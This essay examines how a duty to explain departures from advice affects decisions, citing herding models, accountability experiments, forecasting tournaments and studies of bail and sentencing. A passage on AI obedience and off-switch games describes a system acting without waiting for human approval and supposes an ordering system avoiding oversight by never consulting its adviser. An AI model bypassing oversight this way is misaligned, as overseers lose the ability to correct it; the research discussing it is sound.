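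Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that copying can occur even if smart managers' mistakes are unrelated. In an invented example, an investment succeeds 55% of the time, gaining 10 if it succeeds and losing 20 if it fails. Each manager's signal is right 70% of the time. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, and the second gets a bad one. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is still 55% and the expected loss is 3.5. The second manager invests anyway, because success is still more likely than failure and he wants the market to think his signal predicted success.

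Managers who care only about profit may also copy each other, because earlier decisions can contain more evidence than their own signal. Deferring this way is sensible for each of them. But in both cases, Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, a decision to copy does not reflect what the manager privately knew, so later observers can't learn anything from it.

The duty to explain can hide information in the same way. In the 100 disagreements above, an accurate agent without costs would depart every time, and its adviser would hear about each one. With both costs, 70 of them would be recorded as compliance. The advice would be wrong in about 41 of those 70 cases, and the adviser would not find out.

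Agents with weak reputations may be the most likely to conform. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* argues that a high reputation gives decision-makers more confidence in their own signals and some protection if things go badly. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models fund managers, and in its model those with good reputations can invest in private information while those with poor ones copy. The paper also warns that making funds disclose their holdings more often could make copying easier. Published explanations may have the same drawback, since the Greek companies that copied each other's wording had public reports to copy from.

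But giving reasons could also make people less afraid to depart from advice. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a manager can show what he knows only by investing or not investing. If he could also give reasons that the market could check, a failed departure would not necessarily look like incompetence. A duty to explain might then lower the blame penalty while imposing a justification cost. Boilerplate would not have this effect, because a dumb manager can write it as easily as a smart one.

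### Less reason to check the advice

The threshold model takes p as given, but an agent can often find out more before it decides, and the costs of departing affect whether it does. Stephenson analysed this in a later paper, *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), about a government agency that can research a regulation before deciding whether to adopt it. A higher cost of regulating makes the agency do less research if it would not regulate without further information, and more if it would regulate anyway.

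Research is most valuable to an agency when it is torn between the two choices, because the findings are then most likely to change its decision. A cost encourages research if it makes the agency more torn, and discourages research if it makes the agency less so.

The same thing happens in the threshold model. Suppose the agent can pay to find out for certain which option is right. With V = 10, the most it would be willing to pay is:

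| Initial p | No costs | k = 2 | k = 2, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

An agent that starts at 0.4 would follow the advice if it did no research. Research helps it only if the advice turns out to be wrong, and the cost of explaining then reduces the gain. An agent that starts at 0.8 would depart from the advice if it did no research. Research can help it avoid a failed departure, and the benefit of avoiding one grows with the costs.

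The duty may therefore encourage agents that are inclined to overrule their advisers to check the advice, and discourage those inclined to follow it from checking. The reduced checking is a particular worry when the adviser is usually right, because most agents will then follow the advice by default and have less reason to look for the occasional bad recommendation.

It also complicates the choice of how burdensome to make departures. Stephenson found that an overseer who favours regulation more than the agency does may still want to make regulating burdensome, if that improves the agency's knowledge of what it is doing by enough. An overseer who is more sceptical than the agency may sometimes want to subsidise regulation for the same reason.

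### What a costly explanation tells the reader

Costs reduce the number of departures but make each one more informative. In the example of 100 disagreements, the accurate agent's departures are right 65.5% of the time without costs and 80% of the time with both costs. A reader who understands none of the explanation can still learn something from knowing that the agent thought it was worth writing.

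Stephenson applied this idea to American courts. In "hard look" review, a court examines whether an agency has adequately explained a new regulation. Declining to regulate seldom leads to review, so the status quo has the same advantage as compliance with a governance code. Critics say that generalist judges can't assess technical explanations and that agencies' lawyers can produce a plausible one for almost any decision. Stephenson accepts both points for the sake of argument and shows that the explanations could still be useful because they are expensive to produce.

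In one of his examples, a workplace safety regulator is considering a rule that is equally likely to save any number of lives from 0 to 20. The regulator knows the true number and the court doesn't. The regulator thinks the rule worthwhile if it saves at least 12 lives, but the court would want 18. If the regulator adopts the rule without much explanation, the court can infer only that the number is between 12 and 20, or 16 on average, and will strike the rule down. Suppose the regulator instead puts as much effort into its explanation as it would be willing to make to save four lives. The court can then infer that the rule saves at least 16, which raises the average to 18, just enough to uphold it.

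This works only if the court can tell roughly how much effort went into the explanation, and if the regulator and the court want broadly similar things. In another of Stephenson's examples, the regulator cares about political benefits as well as lives, and might spend heavily to defend a rule that saves nobody. The court is right on average to give weight to the regulator's effort, but it will sometimes be badly wrong.

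The signal is also weak because it reflects an agent's confidence rather than its accuracy. The overconfident agent in the earlier example takes the trouble to explain its departures when it believes it has an 80% chance of being right, but its true chance is 65%. A reader who judged its accuracy by its willingness to explain would trust it too much.

The effort an agency puts into explaining a rule can also help to show that it has researched the rule, because an uninformed agency will be less willing to write a long defence of a rule it expects to be of modest value. Stephenson adds that uninformed agencies may be able to fake a good explanation, but only with more work than an informed agency would need. Where this is true, explaining takes less effort when the reasons are good, so the duty deters careless departures more than well-reasoned ones.

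However, if explanations become easier to produce, agencies have to write more elaborate ones to send the same signal. An agency with many skilled lawyers therefore gains no lasting advantage from them, and readers get longer documents but learn no more from them.

*Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) argues that the courts' demands already make agencies waste serious amounts of time and money on impenetrable explanations, and increase the risk that judges will strike down reasonable rules. It recommends that courts let agencies defend a rule with reasons they come up with afterwards. That would reduce the cost, but if the signalling theory is right, it would also remove some of the information. Stephenson did not test his theory against data, and he acknowledged that judges and officials don't describe their own behaviour this way.

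### The case for obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines mathematically whether an AI system should do whatever people tell it, which may seem safest if overconfidence is the main danger. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, meaning any autonomous system, and the robot decides whether to obey. The model assumes that the two share the same goal but only the person knows what she values. It also assumes that the robot can learn her values from her orders, and that she sometimes gives the wrong order.

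"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then acts on that estimate. If the second robot makes the best possible use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order.

An obedient robot repeats all of a person's mistakes, while a robot that learns her values eventually knows them well enough to obey only when she is right. The more mistakes she makes, the more the second robot can gain in the long run, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

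These results assume that the robot has the right model of what she might care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to her disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Much like the agent in the worked example, it was overconfident, because it took some of her orders for mistakes when she had reasons it could not represent. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much less harmful and made the robot more obedient.

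Milli and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen to obey if each order had been its only evidence. With one common method of estimation, a robot with a good model should nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

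A justification cost is a cruder way to make an agent more obedient. It discourages every departure with a small expected benefit, whether or not the agent's model is good, while their test makes the robot more obedient only when there is evidence of a fault.

The pharmacist's case doesn't quite fit their assumptions. The person in their model has the advantage of knowing her own values, whereas the pharmacist and the ordering system may each know facts that the other lacks. Later work covers this situation by extending a model called the off-switch game. In the original version, an AI system can act immediately or wait for a person who may switch it off, and it never gains by bypassing a rational, fully informed person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each sees only part of the situation, which can give the system a reason to act without waiting. Obvious remedies, such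 as giving the person more information, may even make the system less likely to defer.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the person's rationality is limited, the system will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants, because a system that is certain has no reason to wait for her decision.

None of these models includes a cost of explaining a departure, but some recent ones include a cost of involving a person at all. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the system chooses between acting and asking, and learns from experience when asking is worthwhile. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar choice, but the person has private knowledge of what she values and the system has private knowledge of how good its proposal is likely to be.

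That choice suggests a way around a comply-or-explain duty. If the ordering system had to explain only departures from the pharmacist's advice, and could decide whether to consult her, it could avoid both complying and explaining by never asking for it.

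## Does having to justify a decision make people think harder or conform?

The threshold model treated the agent's confidence as fixed unless it did research. But expecting to justify a decision can change what people think before they decide. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that people who know their audience's view tend to adopt it, while those who don't tend to reason more carefully. This suggests that a comply-or-explain duty tends to encourage conformity, because whoever reads the explanation has already seen the advice.

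### Known and unknown audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The researchers promised some of them anonymity and told the rest to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Of those expecting a conversation, some heard that the other person was liberal, some heard that the person was conservative, and some heard nothing about the person's views.

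Participants also wrote down their private thoughts on each issue, either before or after marking their position on scales. Coders rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric scored 1, and someone torn between disgust at some crimes and worry about executing an innocent person scored 3. Positions also ran from 1 to 7, and higher numbers meant more liberal views.

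| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position taken first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing a stranger with unknown views had the most complex thoughts. Those who knew their audience's politics moved towards it, by about 0.7 points for a liberal audience and 0.4 for a conservative one. (Most participants were fairly liberal to begin with, which may have limited the shift to the right.)

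People who took a position straight away, without writing anything first, hardly shifted toward their audience's view. Tetlock and his co-authors had expected them to shift too, because they thought conformity was a mental shortcut. Those who did conform had apparently imagined how their audience saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. This makes conformity harder to detect, because an agent that has talked itself into agreeing with its adviser will sincerely deny that it deferred. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that other people shift deliberately and return to their earlier views once the audience has gone.

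The gain in complexity was modest. An average of 2.05 is only about halfway between the two answers on capital punishment described above. The experiment also couldn't show whether more complex thoughts led to better decisions, since nobody can mark a position on capital punishment as correct.

Experiments on factual judgements are more useful here. Tetlock and colleagues cite one by Tetlock and Kim, in which accountability made people less overconfident when they predicted things about other people's personalities. Without its overconfidence, the overconfident agent in the earlier example would get 58.5 of the 100 disagreements right, up from 50.5. A justification cost of 2 gives the same result, but reducing overconfidence is better because an accurate agent would have none to lose and so would not give up any good departures.

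More thought can also do harm. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountable people let uninformative details distract them, fell for plausible but faulty reasoning, or became more averse to risk. Someone who expects questions about every detail may feel obliged to use them all.

### A reader who has already seen the advice

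Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically when they learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care more about how people reach a judgement than about the result. Few arrangements meet all these conditions, and Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

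A comply-or-explain duty can meet several of these conditions. A hospital manager can know a lot about medicines, want the right order and have good reason to ask about it. But she can hardly hide the pharmacist's recommendation from a system that has just received it. She may have no opinion about the two suppliers, but the rule still reveals which choice she will accept without an explanation. Company boards know even more about their audience, since many shareholders publish voting policies.

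A duty to explain departures from advice could well create more pressure to conform than the 1989 experiment did. Participants in that experiment had to have the conversation whatever position they took, so agreeing with their partner would only have made it more pleasant. A person or AI system under this duty can avoid the conversation altogether by following the advice.

But knowing that the audience disagrees may make people consider its side. Tetlock and colleagues also measured how one-sided people's written thoughts were. Participants who expected a conservative partner were about as one-sided as those who knew nothing about their partner, and less one-sided than those with no audience. Having to explain may also be less unpleasant than the phrase "justification cost" implies. Accountable participants felt more nervous and embarrassed than anonymous ones, but also enjoyed the experiment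 more.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Quinn and Schlenker, which resembles the pharmacist's case quite closely. They primed participants to care either about getting along with others or about being accurate. Participants then learned that another member of their group favoured a particular solution to a business problem, which was a poor one, and made their own decision. Only some expected to have to explain their decision to this person.

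People who were focused on accuracy and expected to explain their decisions resisted the poor recommendation and made better decisions than the other three groups. Those groups tended to conform, including the one that was focused on accuracy but did not expect to explain its decisions. So having to explain a decision to the person whose advice one is rejecting can make good departures more likely, at least when the agent is focused mainly on accuracy.

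However, the recommendation in this experiment was always poor, so rejecting it always looked like good judgement. We can't tell whether the same people would also have rejected good advice more often. A goal that an experimenter has just primed may also fade once someone has other concerns, such as staying on good terms with the adviser.

### Before or after the decision

In the 1989 experiment, the effect of accountability also depended on whether people had already committed to a position. Among people who took a position before writing their thoughts, those who expected to justify themselves had simpler thoughts than those who did not, whoever the audience was. They mostly wrote reasons why they were right. Taking a position first did not by itself simplify people's thinking, since anonymous participants' thoughts were about as complex whether they took a position before or after writing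 them.

All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their views, so the experiment varied when people committed to a view, not when they learned they would have to justify it. An earlier study by Tetlock, in which people judged a murder case, did vary when they learned this. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early work, accountability helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. People who find out later have already formed an impression and can only go over it, so they miss the chance to read the evidence more carefully.

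Having to defend an earlier choice can also make the next one worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people decided whether to keep putting resources into a failing policy. Participants were most likely to add more when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

A comply-or-explain duty is usually well timed in one respect, because boards and ministers know about it long before they decide, but they often write the explanation much later. A company may settle its board arrangements in spring and draft its governance statement the following winter, when all it can do is defend them. Under the British guideline, by contrast, a minister should normally meet the chair of a scientific committee before rejecting its advice, while the discussion can still change the decision.

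Departures from advice are harder to reconsider when they are repeated. A company that keeps its chair for a tenth year and explains why has a public position to defend in the eleventh. This may be another reason British companies repeated their explanations from year to year. The hospital's ordering system gets a new recommendation with each order, so its earlier explanations need not commit it to anything.

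### Judging the reasoning or the result

Process accountability means being judged on how a decision was reached, and outcome accountability means being judged on how it turned out. A comply-or-explain duty is mainly a form of process accountability, since it makes the agent give its reasons. Early experiments generally favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), a review, cites evidence that it makes people search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities more accurately and put less money into failing investments. Researchers have suggested that people judged on outcomes become too anxious to think flexibly, and that telling people to be accurate gives them no guidance on how to be accurate.

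Patil, Vieider and Tetlock doubt that these benefits carry over to most workplaces. In most of the experiments, people judged on their process did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they faced something like an audience with unknown views. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can satisfy their managers by following it, even if it is defective.

The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. People judged on their process typically expected an interview about their thinking, which could make them feel that the researchers valued their contribution. People judged on outcomes often got only a bonus for good results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock add that "we ask that you explain" conveys more respect than "you will be required to explain", which is closer to a comply-or-explain duty because the duty is a requirement.

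In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people learn to predict an outcome from several clues that were only partly reliable. Process accountability led people to stick too closely to the rules, and outcome accountability led them to stray too far. The first error corresponds to following wrong advice, and the second to departing from right advice.

In two further studies, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers tested whether group norms changed these effects. Norms that focused people on themselves reduced the excessive conformity caused by process accountability, and norms that focused them on others reduced the excessive deviation caused by outcome accountability. A process-based duty may therefore be riskier in an organisation where people already pay close attention to what their colleagues expect. The researchers concluded that the benefits of process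 accountability also depend on how good the prescribed rules are and how much of the outcome is unpredictable.

It may seem odd that outcome accountability encouraged departures, when the blame penalty in the threshold model discouraged them. The difference is that the blame penalty applies only to failed departures. Suppose the agent also lost b whenever it followed wrong advice. It would then depart when

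p > (V + k + b) / (2V + 2b)

With V = 10, k = 2 and b = 5, the threshold falls from 0.68 to about 0.57. This is lower than the 0.6 it would be with no penalty, because the agent now has more to gain from being right and the cost of explaining matters less by comparison. But the threshold never falls below one half, so an accurate agent would not depart too often. The people who strayed too far from the rules probably overestimated their chances of doing better than the rules.

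### Ten months of forecasts

Most experiments on accountability last a single session, which gives people little chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 forecasters from August 2014 to June 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters gave probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the end of 2014, and could update them as often as they liked.

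Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course in forecasting methods, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Outcome forecasters were accountable only for their accuracy, and process forecasters for following good practice. Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of each person's written reasons. In the hybrid group, process and outcome counted equally.

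Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows the score for each group's average forecast, and how often a written explanation led an outside reader to change their forecast.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
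|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, contrary to the view that it harms judgement. The gap was smaller for individuals than for group averages. A typical forecaster accountable for process scored only about 0.02 worse than a typical forecaster accountable for outcomes, and another measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, an advantage that a one-day experiment would have missed.

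Part of the outcome forecasters' advantage may have come from better feedback. They received an accuracy score whenever a question closed. Process forecasters found out what had happened but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended.

The process group's results also hint at box-ticking. In every group, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to report using them, yet its forecasts were the least accurate. Some of its members may have cited the guidelines without getting much help from them, as a board can cite its company's circumstances without having thought about them.

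Their explanations still helped other people. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading an explanation by a process forecaster, and when readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, accuracy improved 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. So writing for a critical reader can help that reader even if it does little for the writer's own accuracy. Under a comply-or-explain duty, an adviser can likewise learn from a well-explained departure.

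Chang and colleagues also compared accountable forecasters with forecasters who answered to nobody, and found a large difference, 0.28 against 0.41. This comparison is weaker evidence because the forecasters without accountability did not come from the main random assignment and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the difference, because outcome forecasters who had not taken the course did about as well as those who had. The lack of feedback could explain much more.

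The tournament was unusually well suited to learning from outcomes because it had more than a hundred questions, all with clear answers. A hospital system that orders medicines every day might get similar feedback if someone checks how the orders turn out, but a board that decides once a decade whether to keep its chair will not. The forecasters also had no adviser telling them what probability to give, so the results don't show how often they would have departed from good or bad advice.

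### At work

Professionals usually answer to several audiences, and the most important one may care about something other than accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever their own constituency would accept rather than the most accurate information.

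This fits the finding on known audiences, but an agent under a comply-or-explain duty wants to please more people than the reader of the explanation. A director who disagrees with the code may conform to satisfy shareholders, or depart from it to satisfy a chairman who wants another term. In the second case, the duty could help just by adding an audience with different interests.

American intelligence analysts have worked under a formal version of process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe a 2007 directive that set eight standards for analysts' work, including careful use of sources, logical argument and attention to alternatives. Only the last standard covered the accuracy of judgements, and it came with caveats about missing information. There are sensible reasons for judging analysts mainly on process. They can't control events, a policy based on a forecast may prevent what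 they predicted, and people judged on accuracy may seek out easy questions.

But Tetlock and Mellers warn that a process can turn into a ritual that serves mainly to deflect criticism. They think some outcome accountability could protect dissenters, because an analyst whose unpopular forecast comes true can point to the result to answer colleagues who called the work sloppy. This works only if someone also tracks how accurate the majority's forecasts are. If the agency investigates only dissenters' mistakes, analysts face the one-sided blame penalty again.

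Whether accountability has done any good is also harder to judge outside the laboratory. Tetlock pointed out to Beck that a politician who moves towards the voters may be a coward or a good democrat, and one who refuses to move may be rigid or principled. Experimenters can separate these explanations by deciding in advance who answers to whom and when. Hall (2015) notes in a later review that researchers have found accountability both reducing and amplifying biases.

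Supervisors' own preferences may matter as much as the written rules. *Systemic incongruity* (Patil, 2014) studied working supervisors and people in laboratory experiments. Supervisors preferred employees who conformed in workplaces that combined process accountability with collectivist values, and employees who deviated in workplaces that combined outcome accountability with individualist values. Those in mixed workplaces had no clear preference. An employee in the first kind of workplace may therefore be right to expect a supervisor to dislike even a well-reasoned departure.

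## What happens when judges, officials and doctors must give reasons for overriding advice?

Participants in the accountability experiments had little at stake, but judges decide who stays in jail and doctors decide who gets a drug. Many of them must give a reason when they override a recommendation. Some professionals override most of the recommendations they receive and others almost none. The effort of giving a reason explains only part of this difference. The quality of the advice and who gets blamed for a mistake also matter.

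### Kentucky's bail law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge sets the terms for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge can require money, which keeps some people in jail because they can't pay, or release the defendant without it, which is known as lenient bail. A pretrial officer, who works for the court, interviews the defendant and phones the judge, who usually decides within a few minutes.

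Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Officers used the same checklist throughout to predict whether a defendant would miss court or commit another offence. Answers to its 12 yes-or-no questions, on matters such as earlier convictions and a settled address, produced a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the score.

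A Kentucky law that took effect on 8 June 2011 added a recommendation of lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges kept the final say, although the Kentucky Revised Statutes' section on *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) says that the court "shall" release these defendants without money up front. According to Albright, judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

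Giving "flight risk" as the reason takes a judge little effort and explains little. The same law that requires a reason also tells courts to consider whether a defendant is a flight risk, so the judge has named the test without saying why this defendant fails it.

Kentucky required more in a few situations. Defendants who couldn't pay their bail earned a $100 credit towards it for each day in jail, and a court that refused to release someone on the basis of this credit had to give its reasons in a written order. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required written reasons for refusing to release some people facing drug charges. A later bill in the Kentucky General Assembly would have required reasons "specific to the defendant" in those drug cases, so writing only "flight risk" would not have been enough.

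### What the recommendation changed

Even before the law, judges could hear a defendant's risk level, and officers calculated it the same way afterwards. Most judges therefore learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If advice works only by informing people, the judges' decisions should have stayed the same.

They changed a good deal. Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now came with a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, 31% of the first group got lenient bail. Afterwards the share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. (She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of defendants would otherwise have changed too.)

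In her second design, she compared only defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Someone who scores 13 poses much the same risk as someone who scores 14, but only the first came with a recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the border than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges had always heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the border were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The recommendation therefore accounts for the other 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who got lenient bail.

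The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, which some may previously have skipped. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that border moved decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, so judges had probably been using the levels in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail near the higher border by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%. The true uncertainty is wider than that range because the data include less than three months from before the law.

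As a further check, she looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0. Any judge could see without being told that these defendants were low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Cover for a visible mistake

Albright attributes the change to blame. In her model, judges care about how their decisions will look and weigh the expected downsides of each choice. They get more blame for releasing a defendant who commits a crime than for detaining someone needlessly, because the crime is much easier to see. McLaughlin and Spiess described the same imbalance.

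Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the resulting criticism would do the judge 10 units of harm. Lenient bail then has an expected harm to the judge of 2. Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would do the judge 3 units of harm. Its expected harm is 1.5, so the judge chooses money bail. If the judge could tell critics that the legislature recommended release, the harm from criticism might fall from 10 units to 6. Lenient bail would then have an expected harm of 1.2, and the judge would switch to it even though nothing about the defendant had changed.

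Anecdotes support both sides of this argument. During bail reform in New York City, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had been out of line with the defendant's risk assessment.

The Milwaukee case resembles the blame penalty in the threshold model, but the Kentucky case does not. Kentucky's recommendation was to release, so judges who departed from it set money bail. Mistaken departures were nearly invisible, so judges had little to fear from overriding the advice. The recommendation seems to have worked mainly by making it safer for them to comply.

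Albright's results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Some judges may have felt bound by a law that said "shall", or taken the law as a sign of what the public wanted. Her study designs make it unlikely that judges were responding to new information about the defendant, but they don't rule out either of these other explanations.

She also cites Hausman's study of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains immigrants. Release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop, but the effect is in the same direction as the earlier evidence.

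### Most judges overrode it anyway

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) were disappointed by the same law. They found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

They also measured how many defendants were released before trial, whether or not they had to pay. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Lenient bail increased much more, presumably because many of the defendants released without paying would otherwise have managed to pay.

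Both findings can be true because Albright measured how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions, while Stevenson and Doleac measured how often those decisions matched it. On Albright's figures, out of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, about 31 would have got lenient bail anyway, 15 got it because of the reform, and 54 got money bail despite the recommendation. So even when the reform was most effective, judges departed from the advice more often than they followed it.

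The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that, in an earlier study, Stevenson found that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months after the law, but more than half of that gain had gone by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

Albright's model can explain the overrides as well as the increase. The recommendation reduced the harm to a judge when a released defendant committed a crime, but that was probably still worse for the judge than jailing a harmless defendant, a mistake no one would see. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that elected judges have a strong motive to avoid looking soft on crime. Having to say a few words on the phone does little to offset that motive.

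They found a similar pattern in Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges for fixed terms. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify non-violent offenders who could safely avoid prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%. In New Jersey, jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Judges there depend on the governor for their jobs, and both recent governors had backed the reform. The reform changed much else, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that judges respond to whoever decides whether they keep their jobs.

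None of this shows whether Kentucky judges followed or rejected the right recommendations. The legislature's choice of cutoff was political. Judges had been giving lenient bail to only 32% of all defendants, and the state now recommended it for 90%. Albright calculates that the recommendation would have matched what judges were already doing if it had covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14. A judge who rejected it may have misjudged the defendant, or may just have worried more about crime, or less about jailing people, than the legislators did.

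### The recommendation and the reason arrived together

Before June 2011, a Kentucky judge could set money bail for a low-risk defendant without having to consider a recommendation. After that, judges had a recommendation and had to give a reason for rejecting it. Both changes applied to the same defendants from the same day, and both stopped at a score of 14.

Albright's designs therefore can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the duty to explain. She compares defendants who scored 13, whose judges had both a recommendation and a duty to explain departing from it, with defendants who scored 14, whose judges had neither. The 30 to 40% is the combined effect of both. To separate them, some judges would have needed to receive the recommendation but be free to ignore it without giving a reason.

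Most of the effect probably came from the recommendation, because saying "flight risk" takes almost no effort. But a judge also had to say it to a court officer who had just reported that the defendant was low or moderate risk, and some judges might find that awkward enough to avoid in a borderline case. The experiments on known audiences are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Even so, more than half of the defendants still got money bail, so the awkwardness can't have been very great.

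### When the recommendation is a mistake

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used arithmetic errors to identify recommendations that were definitely wrong. In Maryland, court professionals fill in a worksheet that turns the details of an offence and the offender's record into a recommended range of sentences. The judge may go outside the range but is supposed to note a reason. About one in ten worksheets contained a calculation error.

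The researchers could recalculate the correct guideline range for each offender, then compare offenders with the same correct range whose judges had seen different ones. Suppose the correct range is one to three years, but someone adds up the points wrongly and the worksheet shows two to five. The error should make no difference if judges ignore the worksheet and reach their own view, so longer sentences would show that judges are deferring to the worksheet.

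According to Albright's summary, sentences moved with the mistakes, whether the recommendation was accidentally too high or too low. For violent offences, judges responded more to recommendations that were too low than to those that were too high. Bushway, Owens and Piehl did not find this asymmetry for property and drug offences, which are simpler and which courts see more often.

Error rates in preparing the advice were lower for common types of offence and among staff who had completed more worksheets. The advice was therefore least reliable in unusual cases, where judges also had the least experience to help them catch mistakes.

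This is the closest field evidence on whether people follow worse advice when they must explain a departure, but it doesn't show that the duty to explain caused them to do so. Every judge had that duty, whether the worksheet was correct or not, so there was no comparison group. Most of the judges presumably didn't know that the worksheet was wrong. A judge who trusts a plausible range is making an honest mistake and may have no contrary view to suppress. It is more worrying if a judge suspects that the range is too high and uses it anyway to avoid writing a reason, but sentencing records don't show which of these happened.

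The errors did limited harm because parole boards, which decide when many prisoners are released, offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence. The net effect on time served appears to have been small. This suggests that a second decision-maker who is free to reconsider a case can undo some of the effects of the first one's deference.

### Antibiotics

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and acute bronchitis, against guidelines, although antibiotics rarely help with either. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested whether doctors would do this less if they had to explain themselves. The randomised trial ran for 18 months in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians.

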